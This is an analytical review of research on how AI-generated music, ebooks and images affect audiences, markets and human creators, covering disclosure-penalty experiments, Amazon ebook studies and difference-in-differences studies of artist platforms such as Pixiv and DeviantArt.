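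In the 2025 survey's blind test, people heard two AI-generated rock tracks and an excerpt from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy, and 97% failed, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). If passing meant judging all three correctly, someone guessing at random would pass 12.5% of the time. With a pass rate of 3%, people would then have done worse than chance, perhaps because many took the AI tracks for human ones. Results from three songs can't show how well people would do with other music.

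Many listeners therefore have AI music without having decided to. In the 2026 survey, 72% of streaming users wanted to know when a service recommends such music. Nearly 57% of the newcomers to Deezer had an AI track in their library. If 72% of these newcomers also want to know, then at least 29% of them both want to be told about AI music and already have some in their library.

Listening figures are hard to interpret as evidence of taste. Some AI songs do sell. DW reports that "Walk My Walk" by Breaking Rust, which is entirely AI-made, reached number one on the US country digital song chart in November 2025. However, Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) found no sustained rise in listening to match the rise in uploads, and Deezer's low figures partly reflect its decision not to recommend AI tracks. Deezer plans to let users remove AI-generated songs from search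 results from December 2026, and the share of users who do so would be better evidence of taste than the share who say they want the option.

### Experiments that find a penalty

Other researchers show everyone the same work and change only what they say about its maker. Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, did this in 16 experiments with 27,491 people. Participants rated a piece of writing lower if they believed AI had written or helped write it, mainly because they found it less authentic. The average drop was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. The researchers tried humanising the AI and presenting the writing as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the drop. They ran the experiments between March 2023 and June 2024, and attitudes may have changed since.

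*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable penalty for an AI label among 254 people who read a story of about 200 words. The average rating was 4.72 out of 7 with a human label and 4.52 with an AI label, but the study was too small to detect a difference of that size (about 4%), so it does not contradict the larger set of experiments. The label had a much clearer effect on beliefs about effort. For the same text, people guessed that a human had spent about 148 minutes and an AI about 6, and those who guessed a longer time tended to enjoy the story more.

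Sarah Wu and Kevin Holmes labeled the same instrumental pieces as composed by either AI or a human, and listeners felt less emotional impact when the label said AI, Music Business Worldwide reports. Wu and Holmes think that people who expect no intention behind the music imagine less of a story as they listen.

People may rate a story lower when they know AI wrote it, but still be willing to pay as much to read it. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had GPT-4 write a story in the style of the author Jason Brown and gave it to 654 people, half of whom believed that Brown had written it. Halfway through, the researchers stopped the story and asked readers how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending. Readers who knew that AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, but the two groups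 offered almost the same amount of money and work and spent about the same time reading.

This was true even among the roughly 37% of participants who said they would pay more for human writing. Those who saw the AI label rated the story half a standard deviation lower than those who didn't, but their offers were no lower. The experiment could have missed a small effect, and since everyone had already read half the story, it can't show how many people would refuse to start an AI-written one.

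The main evidence on the other side comes from songs. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, writing in ProMarket (2026), describe a 2024 experiment with pop and electronic dance music. Listeners liked the AI-generated songs better than the human ones when they did not know the origin. Learning that the songs were AI-generated made them less keen to hear them again and less willing to pay for them. Pop listeners accounted for most of this effect, possibly because people listen to pop partly for the singer but can enjoy a dance track or a one-minute game even if no person made it.

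### Why people say one thing and pay for another

People who prefer human-made work often cannot act on that preference because they don't know which works are AI-generated. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people guessed the origin of 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and named their favourite. People were 22 percentage points more likely to think a picture was human-made if it was their favourite. Among those who most disliked AI art, 47% still picked an AI-generated favourite, only slightly below the 52% expected from random choice, and many of them believed that a person had made it. People may enjoy a picture more because they think it is human-made, or they may think it is human-made because they enjoy it. The data don't show which, but in either case disliking AI art does little to stop people from choosing it when it has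 no label.

Survey respondents also judge AI art as a category, while buyers choose a particular song or book. The University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026) describes three studies in which Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe found that 88% of participants preferred human-made music in the abstract. But after listening for less than a minute, participants rated an AI-generated song just as highly when it was labeled as AI-made as when it was labeled as human-made.

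Even when a work is labeled as AI-made, people's ratings of it and their willingness to pay for it can differ. A reader may think less of a story because nobody struggled to write it and still want to know how it ends. Book reviews may show a similar pattern. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, studied 863 critical Amazon reviews of bestsellers and found that reviewers who suspected AI complained more than other critics about shallow content and poor presentation. Some of them used "AI-generated" mainly to mean generic. The book that drew the most suspicion still averaged 4.1 stars.

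A lower price can outweigh any remaining penalty for AI authorship. Suppose a reader would pay $5 for a story by a person and 6.2% less, or $4.69, for the same story by an AI. If a publisher sells the AI version for $2, that reader will still choose it. On a streaming service, every song costs the listener the same, so a mild dislike of AI music could decide what they play.

### Where a human maker still matters

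Edelblum and Poe did find that people who enjoyed AI music were still 15–25% less willing to endorse it. In Adler's theory, artists become stars because fans talk about them. If so, a song that people enjoy but don't talk about has a poor chance of becoming part of shared culture, though Breaking Rust shows that it is possible.

Attachment to a known artist may be stronger protection. Wendel reports that in the 2026 survey, 54% of people found it unacceptable for their favourite artist to create a full track with little human involvement, although 45% accepted AI for producing, mixing or mastering. This is a stated preference, and fans could act on it only if they knew how the track was made. Such attachment also doesn't protect beginners, who have no fans yet.

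Live performance is harder for AI to replace because audiences pay to be in the room with a human performer. Rosen's argument implies that it also spreads money more widely than recordings do. Musicians, actors and comedians can rely on it far more than novelists or illustrators.

Provenance, a reliable record of who made something, can add value to a work when few people can own it. According to a summary of the economist Alex Imas's essay *What Will Be Scarce?*, one set of experiments found that exclusivity raised the value of human-made art by 44% but AI-generated art by only 21%. Provenance therefore helps people who sell original paintings or signed editions, but is of little use to those who write ebooks or record background music, because their customers buy copies that anyone can have and often don't know the maker's name.

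## What AI-written books did to the book market

Amazon does not tell ebook buyers whether AI wrote a book, so its market is a good place to see what readers choose when they don't know. In a 2026 study of this market, Reimers and Waldfogel found that AI books left readers slightly better off and did not push out authors who were publishing before ChatGPT. In another 2026 study, Chakrabarty and colleagues found that novels with no AI text were earning less than such novels had two years earlier. Both findings can be true because the researchers measured different things in different parts of the market.

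### Many new books, few readers

Reimers and Waldfogel sampled about 331,000 of the ten million English-language ebooks released on Amazon between 2020 and 2025. They had no sales figures, so they used the number of ratings to measure how many people had read each book. In older data, ratings tracked estimated sales moderately well, with a correlation of nearly 0.4 a month after release and 0.6 after seven months. Newer books have had less time to collect ratings, so the researchers projected every book's total to six years after release, using only a few months of ratings for books from late 2025.

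Releases grew fastest in nonfiction. The busiest month of 2025 had 9.1 times as many new travel books as the busiest month of 2022, and 5.3 times as many self-help books. Romance grew 3.1-fold, while general literature and fiction grew only 1.3-fold.

The AI books had an average of about 6 ratings, compared with about 82 for the human-written ones. Part of this gap is because AI books are newer and are more common in some categories than others. Among books from the same category and month, the AI books had about 61% fewer ratings. They also had lower star ratings.

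Much of the gap comes from differences between authors who use AI and those who don't. In eight smaller categories, Reimers and Waldfogel could follow individual authors. More than 40% of the books by authors who started after 2022 contained AI-generated material, compared with about 10% of those by returning authors, and the returning authors who used AI tended to be less successful. When they compared AI and non-AI books by the same author, just over a third of the gap remained. An author's AI books drew 35% fewer ratings than their other books in 2023 and 29% fewer in 2025. Reimers and Waldfogel attribute the smaller shortfall in 2025 to better models, but the change is well within the margin of error.

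Some of the new authors had almost no readers. In the January version of the study, Reimers and Waldfogel found 36 authors who had started publishing in 2024 or 2025 and already had at least 50 books in these eight categories. One had 456 books with 37 ratings in total, and the other 35 authors had no ratings.

### What readers gained

Economists measure how much buyers benefit from a market by consumer surplus, the difference between the most that people would pay for something and what they do pay. Reimers and Waldfogel estimated it with a nested logit, a standard model of how people choose among many products. In this model, a reader picks one of the year's new books or none. A book that many people choose has a high average appeal in the model, which also allows for differences in readers' tastes.

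The "nest" is the set of all books, which are closer substitutes for one another than for going without a book. σ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how close. When σ is near 1, a new book takes almost all its readers from other books, so it adds little. Reimers and Waldfogel used 0.443, an estimate from their earlier research on books. They removed the AI books from each year's releases and calculated how much less the remaining selection would be worth to readers.

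| Year | New ebooks | Share with detected AI | Books without detected AI | Readers' gain from the AI books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | Near zero | About 1.29 million | None estimated |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 1.35 million | 0.4% |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 1.22 million | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 1.45 million | 7.2% |

The gain in this model is roughly the AI books' share of all reading multiplied by 1 − σ. The 7.2% gain for 2025 therefore implies that AI books accounted for about an eighth of reading, though they were more than half of that year's releases. The gain falls to 3.2% if books are closer substitutes than Reimers and Waldfogel assume (σ = 0.75) and rises to 9.8% if they are less close (σ = 0.25).

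The calculation could not have shown a loss, because in a nested logit model an extra book never makes readers worse off. The model assumes they can ignore it effortlessly, but real readers spend time sifting through bad books, and some buy one by mistake. Conversable Economist rightly adds a condition, calling the wider choice a modest social gain if people can easily ignore the low-quality output. The percentages also measure the gain against only the same year's new releases. Readers can buy older books too, so the gain would be a smaller percentage of the benefit they get from all books on sale.

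The estimate has shrunk a great deal since January. In the first version, Reimers and Waldfogel compared all books from 2020–2022 with all those from 2023–2025, without using an AI detector, and found 21% more surplus in the later period. The gain would reach 53% if releases stayed at triple the old rate, so they announced a rise of "a quarter to a half". *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary by the study's publisher, NBER, gives about 5% and 10% for the same two comparisons.

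The May revision replaced this before-and-after comparison with the one in the table, which attributes to AI only the books in which a detector found it. The latest revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), concludes that AI books raised surplus "only modestly". The new title replaces "quality" with "usage", which describes a count of ratings more accurately. The direction of the result is the same in every version, but the figure is unreliable because it fell from 21% to 5% without a change in the question.

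### What happened to revenue per book

One of the five biggest publishers gave Chakrabarty and colleagues daily sales records covering about 95% of the ebooks sold on Amazon. They matched these records to their sample of 14,419 self-published genre novels, released between January 2023 and March 2026, and followed sales until the end of June 2026. None of the novels had a disclosure about whether it contained AI text.

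The 11.3% of revenue that went to novels with more than 25% AI text combines books from more than three years. Their share of sales rose from almost none in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026, when novels with a smaller amount of AI text had another 19%. These are shares of the sales of recent self-published novels. AI's share of everything that genre readers buy must be lower, because many of them also buy older novels and books from traditional publishers.

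The study's most quoted numbers are its growth multiples. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of novels released to date grew 38.3-fold, the number that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19.2-fold, and quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold. Revenue per selling novel therefore fell by 54%. In *What the Viral Study of AI in Self-Published Amazon Books*, Holloway misreads the 19.2-fold and 8.9-fold growth as increases of almost 20% and less than 10%.

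The multiples are a poor measure of dilution even when people report them correctly. The sample contains no books from before 2023, so the catalogue in the first quarter consisted only of that quarter's releases. It would have grown 13-fold by early 2026 even if authors had published the same number of novels every quarter. The 38-fold increase therefore means that an average quarter had about 2.9 times as many releases as the first, which is still a large rise.

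The fall in revenue per selling novel has the same flaw, because most books sell best when they are new. Suppose authors release 100 novels every quarter, and each novel earns $100 in its first quarter and $20 in every later one. In the first quarter, the average is $100. In the thirteenth, the 100 new novels earn $10,000 and the 1,200 older ones earn $24,000, an average of about $26. Revenue per selling novel has fallen by 74%, although no author is doing worse than before.

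Chakrabarty and colleagues also made a much better comparison, between novels from 2023 and novels from 2025. They counted only what each novel earned from pre-orders and its first 90 days on sale, so old books could not pull down the average. Revenue per novel fell in six of the eight genres. Among novels with no AI text it fell in seven, so weak AI books do not fully explain the decline. In the remaining genre, fantasy and horror, novels with no AI text earned 35% more.

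This is the best evidence of dilution in books so far, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the fall. The sample starts after ChatGPT came out, so it can't show whether revenue per novel was already falling before then. Revenue also rose for every group of novels in 2024 before it dropped in 2025, and three years are too few to separate a trend from normal variation. The averages depend heavily on a few bestsellers, and science fiction, the smallest genre, has only about 450 novels in the whole sample.

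Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that a market-wide cause is unlikely because AI arrived latest in the fantasy and horror genre and spread least there. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on one genre, which may have become popular for reasons specific to it. They also show that novels with no AI text held 88% of the top sales ranks where AI was rarest and 63% where it was most common. This is weaker support than it looks, because if AI novels succeed at all, they will hold more of the top ranks wherever there are more of them, even if no human novelist sells fewer copies.

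Reimers and Waldfogel found that less successful authors were more likely to start using AI. Their departure should have raised the average of the group with no AI text. The fall in that average is therefore probably not explained by the most successful novelists leaving the group, which would have lowered it without harming those who remained.

### Kindle Unlimited

Subscribers to Kindle Unlimited pay $12 a month to read as much as they like from a large catalogue. Reimers and Waldfogel found that the catalogue included about half of the ebooks in their sample. Authors in the programme compete for the same subscribers, so AI books could reduce what other authors earn.

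Chakrabarty and colleagues ranked the genres they studied by how many titles had ever been in the subscription programme, then compared the top and bottom of the ranking, leaving out the middle. In both groups, novels with no AI text outsold those with more than 25% AI text. But in the genres where the programme was common, this lead was 8.5 percentage points smaller in sales and 8.4 points smaller in revenue, after adjusting for the month and for how common AI was. A likely reason is that subscribers can try an AI novel by an unknown author without paying extra.

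The ranking covers only eight genres, so each end contains just a few, and those genres differ in other ways. For example, readers who finish several romances a week may be both more interested in subscriptions and less selective about what they read next. For these reasons, Chakrabarty and colleagues do not treat the difference as an effect of Kindle Unlimited.

Their data also cannot separate purchases from subscribers' reading. They calculate revenue as units multiplied by the book's price, before Amazon takes its commission, so an author whose readers mostly subscribe may receive a quite different amount. The headline of Rogelberg's (2026) news report *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* describes AI books as coming "at the expense of paychecks for human authors". That may be so, but neither study measured what authors earned. There is even less direct testimony. Holloway mentions one novelist,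 Jess Michaels, who says her sales dropped sharply as ChatGPT improved.

### Authors who took up AI

AI lets authors publish more, but many who try it don't. Chakrabarty and colleagues followed 824 pen names for up to a year after each one's first novel with more than 25% AI text. More than half (439) released no more such novels. Of the 385 that did, 287 published more novels a month than before. Some of that increase is an artefact, because a pen name that first appeared with an AI novel had a previous output of zero, so a single later book counts as a rise. Output rose for only 311 of the 824 pen names.

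The most productive quarter of the 385 pen names published 60.5% of the group's later AI novels. Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing* describes two people who publish even more. Bill Johns has 445 books on Amazon, all written by ChatGPT, and some have never sold a copy. Coral Hart published 200 romance novels under 21 pen names in one year and reportedly sold about 50,000 copies, an average of 250 per novel. An author who publishes four books a week might be able to live on 250 sales per book, which would be too few for a novelist who writes one book a year.

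Johns tries to release ten books a week, which Krass says is the most Amazon allows. Entangled Text's *95 copies of Amazon's KDP AI rule show no change since 2023* (2026) reports that in 2026 Amazon capped new titles at two per format a week. The cap would stop Johns from releasing ten books a week, but it still allows 104 ebooks a year. Most of the pen names that Chakrabarty and colleagues studied publish far fewer.

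The most profitable AI novelists did not rely on publishing large numbers of books. The highest-earning pen name made $1.7 million in a year from eight novels, and the most successful AI novel sold 80,431 copies for $643,000. These figures, from Chakrabarty and colleagues, make it hard to accept their conclusion that AI reshaped the market "without competing on quality at all", since tens of thousands of people do not usually buy a novel just because there are many others like it.

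Authors who were already publishing before ChatGPT began, as a group, to release more books in 2024. In the latest revision of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel add that these authors' output of books without AI stayed stable, so the additional books contain AI. In the January version, Reimers and Waldfogel could not tell whether established authors were writing more themselves or publishing what a model had written.

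### How output can hold steady while income falls

The average human-written book can earn less even if the number of human-written books stays the same. Suppose readers spend $2 million a year on 1,000 human-written novels, an average of $2,000 each. Then 1,000 AI-written novels enter the market, and total spending rises to $2.1 million, with 12% going to the AI-written novels. The human-written novels share the remaining $1.848 million, an average of $1,848 each, which is 7.6% less than before.

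Novelists who write for enjoyment or in the hope of a hit might well keep writing as much after losing income. Authors may also have begun their 2025 books in 2022. Some may even publish more to make up for lower earnings per book, and AI makes that easier. Lost income would reduce the number of books only after authors gave up, so stable output is weak evidence that they are doing well.

The studies are harder to reconcile on readership. Reimers and Waldfogel found that both the number of human-written books and their use held steady, while Chakrabarty and colleagues found that revenue fell for novels with no AI text. One explanation is that the first study covers every kind of ebook, from cookbooks to novels by major publishers, and the second covers only self-published genre fiction. Readers of a famous author or a textbook have less reason to switch to books under an unknown pen name.

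The averaging method could also matter. Reimers and Waldfogel averaged the logarithm of ratings, which reflects the typical book, while Chakrabarty and colleagues divided total revenue by the number of novels, which gives most of the weight to bestsellers. If one of ten novels sells 10,000 copies, the others sell 10 each, and the bestseller then loses half its buyers, average sales fall by almost 50%, but an average based on logarithms falls by only about 7%. Prices may also have changed, which ratings would not show.

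Neither study shows whether any lost revenue came from dilution or displacement. Telling them apart would require records of what individual readers bought before and after AI novels went on sale. Courts are interested in both because of copyright claims about market dilution.

### Hits and the middle of the market

Reimers and Waldfogel found no improvement at the top of the market, even though more books mean more chances of a hit. They ranked each month's new books within each category and checked whether books at the same rank had more readers when more books were released. Readership rose with the number of releases only below the top 200, and it rose more strongly at lower ranks. In the paper's January version, the unaffected group was the top 100.

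Some of the books further down still sell thousands of copies. In the January version, Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that a book at rank 100 in its category and month sells an average of 2,291 copies in five years, and one at rank 1,000 sells 397. The medians are much lower, at 686 and 57. Better books at these ranks are valuable to romance or crime readers who want another competent book every week. Many working novelists also earn their money at these ranks.

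AI books can reach the top of the market without any improvement there. If an AI novel takes tenth place from a human-written one that would have sold just as well, the tenth-best book has as many readers as before, and this test shows no change. Reimers and Waldfogel's detection results suggest that something like this may have begun. None of the most used books in 2023 were AI books, but in 2025 AI books appeared at higher levels of use than before.

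Chakrabarty and colleagues found that novels with more than 25% AI text made up 10% of the top 5% of titles by early sales, half their share of all titles. But when the researchers listed the 25 best-ranked novels in each genre and quarter, such novels rose from almost none of the new entrants to these lists in early 2023 to 31% at the end of the period. The lists contain only novels from the sample, so they reach much further down the market than Amazon's own charts. If the sample held one in ten of the novels on sale, its 25th-best would rank around 250th in the whole market, roughly where Reimers and Waldfogel start to find an effect.

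The top-earning AI novels also shared more phrases with existing books than the top-earning novels without AI did. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for phrases of five or more words that appear in at most five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a huge sample of the web. Such phrases made up 45.0% of the text of the 50 top-earning AI novels, 37.7% of the text of the 50 top-earning novels without AI, and 19.1% of the text of award-winning literary fiction. Krass calls this a high degree of copying, but the measure doesn't show that a model copied any particular book, and the bestsellers without AI score almost as high. Self-published genre fiction relied heavily on familiar phrasing with or without AI, which may help explain why AI novels found buyers in that market.

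## What image generators did to artists' output and income

The book studies could not establish whether AI caused the fall in novelists' revenue. Studies of images come closer to showing AI's effect, because image generators affected some artists much more than others on the same websites, and researchers can compare the two groups.

### How researchers isolate the effect of AI

The usual method is difference-in-differences. Researchers pick a treated group that AI affects and a control group that it barely affects, and they measure both before and after AI arrives:

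effect of AI = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

Suppose the illustrators on a website post 100 pictures a week before an image generator comes out and 90 afterwards, while the site's sculptors go from 100 to 105. If the illustrators' output would otherwise have grown like the sculptors', they would have posted 105, so the estimated effect is a loss of 15 pictures a week.

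The method assumes that the two groups would have changed in the same way without AI. Evidence that they followed similar trends beforehand makes this more believable but cannot prove it. The method also assumes that AI did not affect the control group. If visitors tired of AI pictures turned to sculpture, and sculptors posted more as a result, the estimate would overstate the illustrators' loss by the amount of the sculptors' gain.

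### A marketplace that let AI images in

Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large website that sells stock images. In December 2022, the site announced that it would accept AI-generated images if sellers labelled them, and it began doing so about six months later. For copyright reasons, it did not accept AI-generated images of real brands. Goldberg and Lam treated each of 1,841 narrow search terms, such as "road rage", as a small market. They compared the markets open to AI images with almost 400 brand-name markets, such as Starbucks and Chanel, that stayed closed.

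Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, gives the latest estimates, all relative to the closed markets.

| | All images | Images made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +136% | −15% |
| Active artists | +47% | −29% |
| Sales | +82% | −28% |
| Estimated quality | +10% | +2% |

The site requires sellers to label an image as AI even if they used AI for only part of it, so some of the artists missing from the right-hand column may have stayed and started using AI.

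Sales of human-made images fell even though the overall market grew, which looks more like AI images displacing human-made ones than just diluting their share of the market. The fall was partly due to a smaller supply of human-made images, but sales fell by more than supply, so the average human-made image sold roughly 15% less often.

The artists who kept working without AI may have noticed little change in their own sales. If 29% of artists working without AI left and their total sales fell by 28%, average sales per remaining artist hardly changed. The same thing happened in the earlier example of novelists competing for one prize.

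The site charges the same for every image, so buyers gained from wider choice rather than lower prices. A journalist who needs a picture of a woman filling up her car is more likely to find a suitable one among 236 new images than among 100. Goldberg and Lam point out that a flood of bad images could have made searches so tedious that buyers left. That would have reduced sales, but sales rose.

The evidence on quality is less direct. Goldberg and Lam trained a model to predict which images had sold before AI arrived, then used it to score new images, so a high score means that an image resembles those that sold earlier. The small improvement in human-made images probably came from weaker artists leaving. "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave," Goldberg told Waikar (2025) in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*.

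The finding on variety changed between versions of the study. In 2025, Goldberg and Lam reported that AI images made the selection more varied. In a 2026 summary, Goldberg wrote that AI images were heavily concentrated in a few kinds of picture, which may limit their value, and that human artists were moving into niches. Niches may not protect them for long, since in the 2025 version AI images took over almost completely in some of the smallest markets.

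A legal requirement may have protected some artists. Sellers need a signed release for any image that shows a recognisable person, which is difficult to provide when the person is AI-generated. In the 2025 version, human-made output fell by about 17% in markets that mainly featured people and 23% in the others. But AI images grew faster in the markets featuring people, so the requirement did not keep them out.

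The brand-name markets are a good but imperfect control group. A photographer who switches from photographing tennis balls to Starbucks cups lowers output in an open market and raises it in a closed one, which exaggerates the estimated effect of AI. Goldberg and Lam repeated the analysis with the closed markets whose images least resembled those in the open ones and got similar results.

### Lost viewers or withheld work

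Artists on this marketplace began uploading less before they had any AI images to compete with. In the six months after the announcement, human-made output in the open markets fell by about 14%. The artists may have expected to lose sales or objected to the site's decision. Two studies of art-sharing websites differ on which motive matters more.

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studied Pixiv, the largest site for art in the style of Japanese animation and comics. In October 2022, the company behind the writing tool NovelAI released an image generator that was unusually good at this style. It suited single illustrations better than comics because it could not keep a character's hair and clothes the same from one panel to the next. A month later, about 22% of new illustration posts were AI-generated, compared with 4% of new comic posts. The study therefore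 compared illustrators with comic artists.

Among artists who were on the site before the launch, illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1% relative to comic artists'. The average illustrator had been posting about 1.6 pictures a month, so the fall amounts to about two pictures a year. Uploads fell by about 15% among the most prolific 1% of illustrators, while the least active half posted 7% more. Studies that look only at prominent artists may therefore overstate the average effect.

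The number of bookmarks per illustration, a sign of viewers' interest, also fell by about 30% relative to comics. Bookmarks matter for income because many artists on Pixiv turn viewers into paying subscribers or customers for commissioned work. This estimate is less secure than the one for uploads because illustrations and comics had already diverged in the two months before the launch. Kim and colleagues attribute that earlier divergence to an unusually large comics fair.

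To test whether competition was responsible, Kim and colleagues compared franchises. Most art on Pixiv features characters from existing games and series, such as *Pokémon*, and AI images were much more common for some franchises than others. Their results imply that, after allowing for comics, bookmarks were about 45% lower for franchises where monthly AI posts equalled half of the earlier human output than for those with no AI posts. Uploads were about 7% lower, but that difference could be due to chance.

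The illustrators most exposed to AI also stopped using some of the search tags common on AI posts, and they drew characters from more franchises. Both changes make sense as ways to avoid competing with AI, but they would do little for an artist whose only worry was that a company might train a model on her work.

That worry is the main explanation in *Hiding From Generative AI* (Lin, 2024). In November 2022, the art site DeviantArt launched its own image generator, DreamUp, and by default made all the art on the site available for AI training. It reversed the default two days later, but many artists had already protested. One told Dazed, "I just deleted it all" (*‘I feel betrayed’*).

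Lin compared 4,388 digital artists with 559 craft artists, who make things like jewellery and dolls. None of them used AI, and the site had featured all of them in its daily showcase before 2021. After the launch, the digital artists posted 21% less relative to the craft artists. Other calculations gave falls of 10–19%. The true effect could be larger because artists who deleted their accounts were missing from the data, or smaller because the craft artists posted slightly more than before.

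Lin then looked at about 1,500 of these artists who also posted on Instagram. The digital artists among them posted 24% less on DeviantArt but about as much as before on Instagram. Views and downloads of their DeviantArt work did not clearly fall. She concludes that the artists were making as much art as ever and keeping some of it off DeviantArt.

The evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The margin of error for posting on Instagram runs from an 18% fall to an 8% rise, so posting there could have dropped by nearly as much as on DeviantArt. The margin for views is wider, from a fall of about a quarter to a rise of more than a third. DeviantArt's digital artists may well have lost viewers without the study detecting it.

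Two other studies that Lin describes are better evidence that artists withheld work. In one, a stock photo site released 25,000 images for AI research, and the photographers whose work was included cut their uploads by 40%. Competition from AI would have affected the site's other photographers too, so it is unlikely to explain the difference. In the other, artists on the Chinese platform LOFTER posted 40–50% less after it introduced an image generator, and the decline continued after LOFTER removed the generator.

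Both motives are probably at work, in proportions that depend on how each site treated its artists. They affect culture differently. Art kept off DeviantArt may still find an audience elsewhere, but if artists see no point in drawing for fewer viewers and customers, they don't make the art at all.

### When cheap pictures brought in more orders

Three days after NovelAI released its image generator, hackers stole it and put it online for anyone to use. It spread quickly in China, where people had had little access to such tools. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) examined the leak's effect on Mihuashi, a Chinese website where customers commission artists. The study compared orders for full-length portraits of anime characters, which the leaked model made well, with orders for wallpapers, which it did not.

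Converted correctly to percentages, Zhang and colleagues' results show a 47% fall in the average price, a 235% rise in orders and a 76% rise in revenue. Their headline figures are 64%, 121% and 56%, because they read changes in logarithms as if they were percentages. Those figures cannot all be right, since a 64% fall in price with 121% more orders would reduce revenue by a fifth. Early accounts of Goldberg and Lam's study made the same mistake, reporting a 78% rise in images when its results section gives 119%.

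Cheap orders for personal use accounted for most of the growth, while the market for commercial art changed much less. Artists who had registered before the leak won 97% of the orders completed after it, so newcomers with AI tools did not displace them.

The results on Mihuashi may differ from those on the stock image site because Mihuashi's customers hire an artist, comment on drafts and ask for changes, and AI can make that artist faster. On the stock site, an AI image is a finished product that competes with a photographer's. Zhang and colleagues note that image generators at the time could not make small corrections on request. Newer ones can, so customers may need an artist less today.

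Artists as a group received 76% more money but for more than three times as many orders, so their hourly pay may not have risen. An artist who used AI to halve the time each portrait took would have earned about as much per hour as before, while one who still drew everything by hand would have earned about half as much per hour, unless the new orders were simpler. Zhang and colleagues did not observe working time or who used AI. They also measured prices by the low end of customers' posted budgets, which may differ from what artists received.

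The study has one treated category, one control category and less than five months of data after the leak, so it cannot separate the effect of the model from anything else that made character portraits popular that winter. It does show that cheaper production can bring in customers who could not afford an artist before. Studies of art-sharing sites would miss that kind of growth because they count posts and bookmarks.

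### Jobs and earnings

Income from one website is a poor measure of a whole career, since an illustrator may also teach, sell prints or work for a publisher. In *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, Makridis (2025) used US government data from 2017 to 2024 to compare artistic occupations, which he ranked by the share of their tasks that a language model could do or help with. Makridis's *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing* gives the scores, which range from about 0.04 for dancers to 0.70 for music directors and composers, with animators and special effects artists at 0.54.

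Through 2023, earnings in the more exposed occupations did not fall relative to less exposed ones, and some estimates show a small rise. Employment grew more slowly in the exposed occupations in 2023, but only in some versions of the analysis. In *Post-ChatGPT* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), Makridis calls the results "somewhat positive" but warns that they are statistically uncertain and cover only the early days of generative AI.

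This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in artists' pay, but it could easily miss losses among illustrators. The scores measure exposure to language models, not image generators, and each occupation includes people in very different markets. The averages also leave out artists who have moved to other work.

Makridis found that artists in the more exposed occupations worked longer hours from 2022 to 2024, while their earnings rose modestly in 2023 and then fell part of the way back. If hours rose faster than earnings, these artists were earning less per hour. AI is unlikely to be the whole reason, since ChatGPT wasn't released until the end of November 2022.

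Artists describe a much worse market. Jiang, Taylor and Agnew surveyed 378 professionals between October 2025 and January 2026 for *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026). Of those who answered, 54% said AI had reduced their income, 90% saw fewer opportunities to earn, and 61% reported disruption to their job or business. One had lost a job, and another was down to a single freelance contract. A few had gained, including an illustrator whose customers had become more interested in handmade work.

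These percentages do not describe artists in general. Jiang and colleagues recruited mostly through social media and told people the survey was about AI's effects on their work, which would attract those with complaints. Almost all respondents disliked generative AI. Even in this group, 43% reported no clear effect on their income, so losing opportunities does not always reduce earnings immediately.

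The survey and the government data may both be accurate. The survey is more recent, and it covers only visual artists, many of them freelancers. Clients can stop commissioning a freelancer without laying anyone off, so the lost work may not appear in figures for salaried jobs. In the earlier labour market studies that Goldberg and Lam cite, the largest effects were in coding and writing jobs that are easy to automate, so writers may have felt the effects before most other creative workers. An average for all artists would hide this.

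### Newcomers

Established artists kept nearly all the work on Mihuashi, which fits the theory that customers prefer a known name when they cannot judge beginners. But Zhang and colleagues counted everyone who had registered before the leak as established, even those who had never won an order. Goldberg and Lam found that weaker artists left the stock image site, but weaker artists are not always new. On Pixiv, the most prolific illustrators reduced their output the most.

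None of these studies measured whether fewer people start out as artists. Kim and colleagues, like Lin, needed to know how artists behaved before AI arrived, so they followed only artists who were already posting. Their samples therefore leave out anyone who would have become an artist but never started. Some of Jiang and colleagues' respondents said that younger artists were giving up because they saw no future in art, but nobody has counted how many.

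New illustrators kept joining Pixiv after the launch. By the end of March 2023, about 109,000 who mostly worked without AI had posted there for the first time since the launch, compared with 23,000 who mostly used it. The AI users posted about five times as often, averaging 15 pictures a month against 3. A beginner without AI had to find an audience among far more pictures than beginners had faced a year earlier. Researchers could test whether this discouraged people from joining by comparing the number of new illustrators with the number of new comic artists, before and after the launch.

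### Art without pay

A fall in income would do less harm to culture if artists kept creating without pay. Pixiv is a good place to check whether they do, because only about 2% of its established illustrators regularly linked to a site where they sold something. Uploads by these sellers fell by 14.3% after the launch, compared with 9.4% for the rest. The difference was only marginally significant, though it was clearer when Kim and colleagues excluded AI posts.

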